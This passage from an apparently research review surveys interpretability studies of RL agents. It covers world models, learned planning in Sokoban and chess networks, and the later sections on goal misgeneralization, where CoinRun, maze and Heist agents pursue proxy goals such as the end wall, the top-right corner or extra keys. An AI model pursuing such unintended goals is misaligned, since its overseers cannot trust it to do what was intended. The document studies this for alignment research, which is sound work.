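Faithfulness requires the representation to keep the full state, including parts that don't affect reward. In the corridor, an encoder that stores only the distance to the exit fails the second condition because it gives red and blue states at the same distance the same representation, yet it is the ideal encoder under bisimulation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require the full state so that the same model can serve any task, but a model that fails their definition may still track everything that matters for its own reward.

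LRC can also be low for a model that predicts reward perfectly. Suppose the wall colour changes at random, and the encoder stores the distance divided by 10 and the colour as either 0 or 10. The best possible model predicts every distance exactly and always predicts 5 for the colour. If all states are equally common, the variance is about 0.08 for the distance component and 25 for the colour, so LRC is about 0.3 percent. The measure assumes a deterministic environment, which this example violates, but any irrelevant, hard-to-predict component with a large variance would have a similar effect.

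This objection has less force in the three tasks that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used, because they have no distractors and positions and velocities all help determine what happens next. The researchers also translated the predicted representations into physical states and compared those with the simulator. The image-based models did somewhat better on this measure but still did worse than the others, and agents could still earn high reward when rollouts were inaccurate. These models' errors therefore involved relevant variables, not only incidental detail.

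A planner that looks three steps ahead needs to rank a few short action sequences correctly, and it can do that with a model that misplaces the pole after thirty steps. Large errors in long predictions therefore don't show that the model fails to capture the consequences the planner uses. Measuring the error in predicted reward and value over the sequences the planner considers would test this directly. He et al. came close to doing so for MuZero, and found small errors over short sequences that the agent was likely to choose.

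### World models recovered from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The theorem has several premises. The environment has finitely many states, all of them fully observed. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. It follows that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P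 with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for n = 51 and 0.033 for n = 501. Agents that can achieve longer sequences of goals must therefore have more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent optimizes only for what happens immediately after its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the probabilities.

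The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with an unknown probability, and the agent can try it 50 times. One goal is to reach that state at most r times, and the other is to reach it more than r times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action reveals which one it picked. If its choice switches at around r = 15, the probability is about 15/50, or 0.3.

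In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of this procedure recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it extracts the same model from any two agents that always choose the same actions. This holds even if one agent plans with an internal simulator and the other looks up the right action for every history and goal in a table. The theorem therefore establishes that the policy contains information about the environment's dynamics, but not that any layer represents those dynamics, that the agent plans with them, or that states with similar consequences lie close together in the agent's representation. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show how the agent uses the model.

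The theorem also doesn't cover most of the agents discussed so far, because they learn to maximize a single reward. With one reward, many different models can satisfy value equivalence. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied how many goals it takes to narrow these models to one, given an agent's Q-values as well as its policy and rewards. Their method, P-learning, keeps the Q-values fixed and searches for transitions consistent with them.

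In a finite environment without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough in theory to determine the dynamics. If each possible next state has a different value of r(s′) + γV(s′), then Q(s,a) identifies the next state. The corridor is an exception because this value is the same for red and blue states at the same distance. With random transitions, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

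In practice, a few goals were often enough to extract an accurate model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on Reacher with four goals defined by the fingertip's position. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside that model was nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, which had not been one of the agents' goals.

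Among Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, those that earned more reward had Q-values that yielded more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The correlation of −0.11 for TD-MPC2 doesn't contradict this, because it was measured across different tasks rather than across agents on the same task, and it concerns the dynamics network that the agent plans with. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that policy and value networks may hold predictive information that the dynamics network lacks.

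Some of the extracted models' accuracy may come from P-learning itself, which trains a new network that could favour simple, smooth dynamics. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, one agent learned position goals and another learned velocity goals. Their extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models, but a bias in the extraction could also produce shared errors. P-learning also uses only the agent's outputs, so it would recover the same model from two networks with the same Q-values and policy, even if one grouped states by colour and the other by distance.

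## Do agents encode their own future actions?

A value is a single number, and very different futures can produce the same one, such as reaching a central exit from the left or from the right. A plan is more specific, because with four possible moves there are over a million different sequences of ten. If a probe can predict from an agent's activations which ten moves the agent will make, those activations contain much more than an estimate of future reward.

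But in a game without randomness, the observation and the policy largely determine what the agent will do, so a powerful enough probe could compute the moves itself. Researchers therefore use simple probes and compare them with probes trained on the raw observation.

### A plan spread over the board

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. It could not pull boxes, so one wrong push could make a level unsolvable. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. All the layers update three times before each move, in rounds called ticks. The agent learned from reward alone, without an explicit world model or a loss for predicting the next state.

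The researchers probed for two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will next do so

Each linear probe classified a square as up, down, left, right or never. It used only the 32 numbers at that square, so it had 160 weights. "Never" is the correct label for most squares, so the researchers scored the probes with macro F1, which counts all five labels equally and penalizes a probe that always predicts "never".

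In every layer, these probes scored far higher than probes on the raw observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-observation probes a lot but barely helped the network probes, so the network had already gathered the information relevant to each square at that square. The raw-observation baseline is weak, because a probe that receives nine squares can't locate a distant target. The gap shows that the network combines information from across the board, but not that it uses the result to choose moves.

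### How the plan develops

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, a path grew forward from a box or backward from a target over successive ticks. In others, a longer route replaced a short but blocked one. The researchers interpret this as a search from both ends in which the network evaluates and revises its plans. These selected examples are the weakest part of the evidence.

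A more systematic test kept the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became better at predicting the agent's later moves. The board had not changed, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more readable plans gained more from the extra thinking time. This correlation is less informative, since any two abilities that improve during training will be correlated.

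### Changing the route

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers added the probes' weight vectors to the activations in levels with a short and a long route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and gave a direction for the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in percent.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
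|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The intervention specified only part of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. This is better evidence of planning than a change in the next move alone would be. But the levels were handmade and much simpler than ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study on difficult levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The two projects share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, but used separately trained agents. A probe for box directions predicted over 90 percent of box moves up to 50 steps ahead. Interventions with this probe redirected boxes 49 percent of the time on average, and 82.5 percent of the time if the box could go in any of the other three directions that didn't obviously trap it.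 For the agent's own moves, the corresponding rates were only 7 and 21 percent.

The low figures for the agent's moves seem to conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent more reliably than the boxes. A later study suggests that the agent's planned path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, which could explain the difference. The hand-built levels tested the agent while it was walking towards the boxes, whereas the difficult levels included both walking and pushing.

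The agent in the 2024 study sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and that forcing it to idle for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to delay irreversible moves while its network was still computing a plan.

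### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the 2024 network's channels. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all squares. Of the 96 channels, 59 showed the future path of the agent or a box. For example, a channel for "right" is active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3 percent.

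The weights between these channels show how the network builds a path:

1. Boxes and targets activate nearby squares in the path channels.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

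This supports what Bush and colleagues had inferred from examples, that the agent searches from both ends. The weights in step 2 also encode where a move leads, so they form part of a transition model, even though the agent was not trained with a loss for predicting transitions. An automated version of the analysis found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

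In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question, but not the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had co-written. On average, the team recovered 75.8 percent of the paper's findings. It did best on the probing results but did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. This only modestly supports the original study, because the research agents' language models may have learned about the paper in training.

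Researchers still disagree about whether the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate value for each candidate plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the path activations work somewhat like values, because stronger paths suppress weaker ones. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether the label fits depends on whether this suppression counts as evaluation.

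The path activations don't behave like ordinary values. The agent loses 0.1 reward with each step, but the activations don't reflect the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network therefore represents which route the agent will take, but not the value of that route.

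### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They studied the network that proposes Leela's moves, without the engine's usual search, using 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

A probe predicted the square where the third move would end with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers then used activation patching, in which they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original board. Patching the square where the third move ends, in a middle layer, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.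 The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that call for look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) could still detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The importance of later moves varied greatly with the type of position. Leela also seemed to consider alternative lines, since disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose another.

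A network can also find the right plan but not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded move choices from Leela's intermediate layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the winning move in 71.7 percent of these puzzles. A decoded plan therefore does not reliably predict what an agent will do, even if the plan influences its output.

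Leela's training also limits what the chess results show about learning from reward. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned to imitate the search output of an earlier version. It may have learned to look ahead because its training targets came from a procedure that looks ahead.

### Language models in grid worlds and tic-tac-toe

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square, reasoning in writing before each move. Probes predicted what a cell contained from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates. A nonlinear probe was right about 70 percent of the time, and a linear one 39.1 percent. The decoded maps were coarse, usually placing the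 agent and the goal near their true positions but recovering walls less reliably.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the probe could also explain the gap. Suppose one activation stores the goal's column, g. To decide whether the goal is in column x, the probe must check whether x equals g. A weighted sum of x and g can indicate which is larger, but not whether they are equal. The linear probe would therefore fail even if the activations stored the goal's position this simply.

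The researchers also trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations. The network predicted the first move correctly in 41.5 percent of cases using activations from before the model reasoned, and in 66.5 percent using activations from after. But it predicted the first five moves together more accurately from the earlier activations, at 7.3 percent. The decoded map also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from 75 to 60 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the surroundings and the longer plan towards the next action.

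The evidence for longer plans is weak. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 percent of the time, but a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would do much better. If the goal is above and to the right, and the agent moves only up and right, choosing randomly between those two moves would match all five about 3 percent of the time and the first move half the time. The higher score for the next move after reasoning may also occur only because the model had just written down its choice.

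Interventions did not show that the model uses the activations the probes read. Patching a single layer at those positions had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer.

The study didn't train the model on grid worlds, so it can't separate the effects of reward from what the model had already learned from text. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning and tracked their activations during training. In a middle layer of the best model, the stage of the game became much more prominent, while strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained much less prominent. The trained model chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57 percent of the time.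 Nagar and Tan conclude that training mainly made the model rely more on information already explicit in the prompt.

The measure of prominence relies on a t-SNE map, which can distort distances, but the result for mirrored boards doesn't depend on the map. The contrast with Sokoban could have several causes. The DRC's layout matches the board and its task rewards long plans, whereas the language models received a reward for each move.

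### Plans alongside surface features

A probe can read a plan, or any other quantity, that has little effect on which states are close together in the network's representation. The Sokoban network stores the layout as well as its plans, and eight of its channels mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent. Walls, boxes and targets also looked the same in every level, so these experiments could not test whether the network ignores irrelevant differences in appearance, such as wall colour.

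We also can't tell from an agent's plan which goal it serves. If a lamp always hangs over the exit, the same plan leads to both.

### Activations that the network never produces

Interventions can give misleading results if they put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that several common methods do this. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though both original points are on its edge.

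This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network answers "A" if any unit in its next layer is active. One of those units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Both leave the unit above at 0 and produce the answer "A" through other units. One natural input of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A" as predicted. But the change comes entirely from the unit above, which no natural input activates. The experiment would seem to confirm how the network recognizes class A, even though the answer changed through a different mechanism. When the researchers moved the altered activations back into the natural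 range for class A, the effect disappeared.

The Sokoban interventions could have the same problem, because Bush and colleagues added the probe's whole weight vectors to the agent's activations at several squares on every step. Their tests with random vectors show that not every large disturbance produces the detour, but the probe's vectors could still produce it through a mechanism the agent doesn't normally use. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change needed to bring the probe's output to a chosen level, but high levels could still make the agent act randomly. In the chess experiments, the copied activations came from a real board, but the network would not normally combine them with activations from another board.

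Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in many contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range. Some of the Sokoban evidence avoids the problem of unnatural activations, because the probes predicted moves during ordinary play and Taufeeque and colleagues used the network's weights to trace how paths grow.

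## What happens inside agents that pursue the wrong goal?

In several games, researchers have separated two goals that coincided during training, watched the agent pursue the wrong one, and examined its network. They found no single place where the network stores its goal. Some parts respond to the intended goal and others to something that accompanied it in training. The agent's choice depends on which parts have more influence in a given situation.

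### CoinRun with the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first reported the CoinRun experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022 under the name goal misgeneralization. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then moved the coin from the far right to a random reachable place. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they usually headed for the end wall instead of the coin.

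An agent that only runs to the right still touches many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. An untrained program that cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 percent. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

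Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Even when the share was only 2 percent, the agents ran past the coin much less often. The agents could therefore learn to pursue coins, but the original training levels gave them no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

### Two outputs with different wrong goals

In these agents, the policy and the value function shared an encoder, but only the policy chose actions during play. To find out what the value estimate depended on, Langosco and colleagues compared its average across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

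Langosco and colleagues then let agents walk through the end wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent following that estimate would have stayed there or come back. They conclude that training had led the policy to move right and the value estimate to favour the wall.

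No training level had anything beyond the wall, so training had never corrected either output there. The experiment shows how the two outputs generalise to unfamiliar images, and they may not have conflicted during training. Still, a researcher who inferred this agent's goal from its value estimate would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### A coin feature in an agent that ignores coins

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found what looked like the intended goal inside a CoinRun agent. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps and found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in the third of its five convolutional layers, which process image patches.

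They used attribution, which divides the value estimate among a layer's activations. If A is the list of activations and F is the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate, the contributions are

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the estimate along the way. The contributions sum to F(A) − F(0). Coins usually contributed positively, and buzzsaws and enemies negatively. Once, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

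To test whether the features affected behaviour, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw feature. The agent then failed 12.76 percent of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37 percent, while its other failures did not measurably change. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.20 percent of levels this way, so the edited agent could still detect many buzzsaws by other means. They also edited a feature for enemies, but not the coin feature.

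jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the CoinRun experiments, tested this same agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored them too. The positive attribution had not shown that the agent would pursue a coin elsewhere. As Hilton and colleagues had noted, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so the network can divide the credit between them in many ways.

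A small example shows why attribution on training images can't settle the matter. Let c be 1 when a coin is visible and w be 1 when the end wall is visible, and let each be 0 otherwise. One network raises its value estimate by c + w, and another by 2cw. When both objects are visible, each estimate rises by 2, and the formula above assigns 1 to the coin and 1 to the wall in both networks. But when only the coin is visible, the first estimate rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

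jbkjr and Langosco repeated the attribution analysis on levels with moved coins. Coins generally no longer contributed positively. Several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none detected coins in every context. They described the evidence about features as somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton, who led the earlier study, agreed in a comment that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he objected that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose directions in the activations and to measure how much those directions contributed. The method keeps only the most important directions, so it could have left out a direction representing the coin that still contributed a little. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on the altered ones.

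Even if that test showed a weaker contribution, the early layers could be responding less to a moved coin, or the later layers could be giving the same response less weight. Hilton also pointed out that the agent had learned on an older version of CoinRun that displays the agent's velocity in a corner of the image. The altered levels came from a newer version without this display, which introduced an unintended difference from training.

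Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, argue that their CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin at all. They trained a second policy on levels with moved coins to choose, at each step, whether to follow the agent or an expert. When this policy received the raw image, it chose the expert in 11.4 percent of steps with a coin and never without one. When it instead received the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, it chose the expert in 6.1 percent of steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without, mostly near ledges.

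This evidence is indirect. Coins often lay on ledges, so a policy could do well by asking for help there even if the activations contained the coin's position. A probe trained to detect the coin would be a better test. The two results are compatible, because Hilton and colleagues found the coin feature in an earlier layer of a different agent. A network could detect coins in its middle layers and discard most of that information before its final layers.

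### A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the mouse agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at some square, excluding mazes with the cheese in that 5×5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these new mazes.

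A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was near the corner, and cheese that was near the square where the routes separate, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that only minimizes steps, and Mini and colleagues suggest that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

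### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely action at the point of choice in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

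The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information. A comparison with 11 randomly chosen channels supports both points. The table shows the average change in action probabilities, in percent, across all squares of 30 mazes.

| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
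| 11 random channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed, but they also had more effect than the random channels when the location was the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect stronger results if the channels encoded only the cheese's location.

They could also often send the mouse towards a chosen part of the maze by setting one matching activation in channel 55 to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer. To measure this, they computed the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to a target. Averaged over all squares of 13×13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels.

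These numbers are probabilities per move, not success rates. If each of ten moves has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has only about a 1.3 percent chance of making all ten without a detour. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were also harder to reach. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

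Another intervention used a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese when the mouse is at its starting square. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. At the starting square this was bound to happen, because

A(cheese) − [A(cheese) − A(no cheese)] = A(no cheese)

so the later layers receive exactly what they would receive if there were no cheese. The more informative result is that subtracting the same vector also worked after the mouse had moved.

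Adding the cheese vector, however, didn't make the mouse more likely to seek cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner did attract the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If either vector measured how strongly the network favoured a goal, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. The cheese vector seems to encode that there is cheese at a particular place, since it worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original location.

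### Channel 121

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a student project on the same agent, examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the choice of action. The researcher made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 differed strongly between the two mazes. They summed to about 36 when the way to the cheese was up, and to no more than about 10 when the researcher rotated the mazes so that it was not.

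The next test used mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and going up led to one of them. In each maze, the values in channel 121 added up to more than 30. The table gives percentages for 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere.

| Going up leads to | The mouse goes | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
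| the cheese | up | 99.5 | 34.7 |
| the corner | up | 0.2 | 60.4 |
| the cheese | another way | 0 | 4.4 |
| the corner | another way | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the activation was high in the training-like mazes, the way to the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When it was high in the shifted mazes, the mouse still went up 95 percent of the time, but that was the way to the cheese only 39 percent of the time. The later layers thus responded to the channel as before, but a high activation no longer reliably indicated the way to the cheese.

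The shifted mazes also suggest that other parts of the network favour the corner. With channel 121 high, the mouse went up in 99 percent of the mazes where this led to the corner, but in only 89 percent of those where it led to the cheese. However, the researcher did not control for distance. In the training-like mazes, the decision point was closer on average to both the cheese and the corner, which may account for part of the difference between the two columns.

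To test whether the channel causes the mouse to go up, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent. It reached the cheese in 15.7 percent of the mazes where it had previously failed, and failed in 3.5 percent where it had previously succeeded, with both figures given as shares of all the mazes. The result supports a causal effect on moving up, but the test favoured the intervention because the mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese. Weakening any tendency to go up might therefore help. Repeating the test with other channels set to zero would show how much the choice of channel mattered.

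Channel 73 had almost the same pattern for going right. In the shifted mazes where its activation was high, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time, but the cheese was to the right in only 33 percent. So the mouse might reach the top-right corner through separate tendencies to go up and to go right, without any part of the network representing the corner as a destination.

The researcher hypothesizes that many such components each push towards an action, and the final layers add up the pushes. Suppose the total push towards the cheese is 10 divided by its distance in squares, and the push towards the corner is always 1. The mouse then goes to the cheese if it is less than ten squares away, and otherwise to the corner. In training, both pushes usually favour the same action, so the reward does little to remove the push towards the corner.

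One commenter compared this to shard theory, which describes a trained network as a collection of motivational circuits that different situations activate. The researcher also guessed that the agent learned first to go to the corner and then to seek cheese, without fully losing the earlier tendency. Nobody has tested this for the mouse, although agents trained on coloured shapes did keep preferences from earlier goals.

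### Goals in Craftax

A task with one mouse and one piece of cheese might be too simple to require a stored goal. A 2025 study therefore used Craftax, a game in which an agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The researchers used PPO to train a transformer agent with about five million weights over a billion steps of play. They expected the game's long chains of tasks to encourage reasoning towards goals.

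Researchers trained linear probes on an agent's activations to predict which goals and subgoals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly, though the probes could have missed goals that it encodes nonlinearly or that the researchers did not think to test for.

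Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on single rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the resulting weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

This shows that a small change can redirect an agent that already has most of the necessary skills, but not that the original agent had a goal stored in those weights, because the further training may have created the new behaviour. The researchers think the weights hold immediate associations between situations and actions, closer to reflexes than to long-term planning. They found separate sets of weights for particular goals, but no common component that they could set to any goal.

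### Keys, chests and gems

Agents can also learn to pursue something that is useful only as a means. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

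A later study examined an agent in Heist, the game this task was adapted from. In Heist, an agent may need to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researchers tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so it didn't need any key to reach the gem. It still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

In this network, unlike in the mouse agent, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different levels of activation. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94 percent of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 percent.

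The researchers explain this by how the activations change during an episode. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they move towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Raising all the activations would therefore make them resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why lowering the activations sends the agent to the red key.

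Setting the activations in three arms to zero made the agent always go to the fourth. It still avoided the altered arms when the objects were swapped. The intervention therefore changed which places the agent would visit and had no lasting connection to a particular key. It is also better evidence than the uniform shift, because zero lies within the normal range of these activations and the largest shifts do not. Most of the results come from one stage in the training of one network, so another Heist agent might work differently.

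### Goals without a goal variable

Langosco and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour, without assuming that the network represents the goal explicitly. They illustrated this with scripted paths through a grid, calculating the probability that each path came from an agent rather than a "device". The agent heads for some square, with occasional random moves, while the device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it by a fixed rule. The probability of an agent was above 0.999 for a path to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route.

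This calculation uses only the path, so it can't show whether the network represents a goal. If tendencies to go up and right reliably bring a mouse to the top-right corner, its paths could count as goal-directed even if no activation or weight represents the corner.

Together, the cases suggest that an agent's goals may be spread over many tendencies to act, each of which depends on the situation. The maze agent provides the best evidence, because interventions on different parts of its network changed its behaviour in different ways. However, the 11 cheese channels come close to storing a goal's location, although other parts of the network also help control the mouse. The CoinRun evidence is less direct, because it shows that the policy and value estimate can favour different things but not how the network produces either one.

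All these networks are small, and in CoinRun and the mazes an agent can do well by reacting to the current image. Networks trained on Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, learned to build routes from boxes to targets. Agents may therefore learn more explicit goals when short-sighted moves can make them fail. But Craftax also requires long sequences of actions, and researchers found only what looked like reflexes in agents trained on it.

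## Can representations reveal a wrong goal before behaviour does?

An agent's weights determine how it will act in situations it has never met. If it is going to pursue the wrong goal there, the cause is already in the network, and researchers might find it before the agent does any harm. The argument for this hope has three premises:

1. The agent's activations encode whatever its goal depends on.
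2. Researchers can read that encoding.
3. What they read in familiar situations still holds in new ones.

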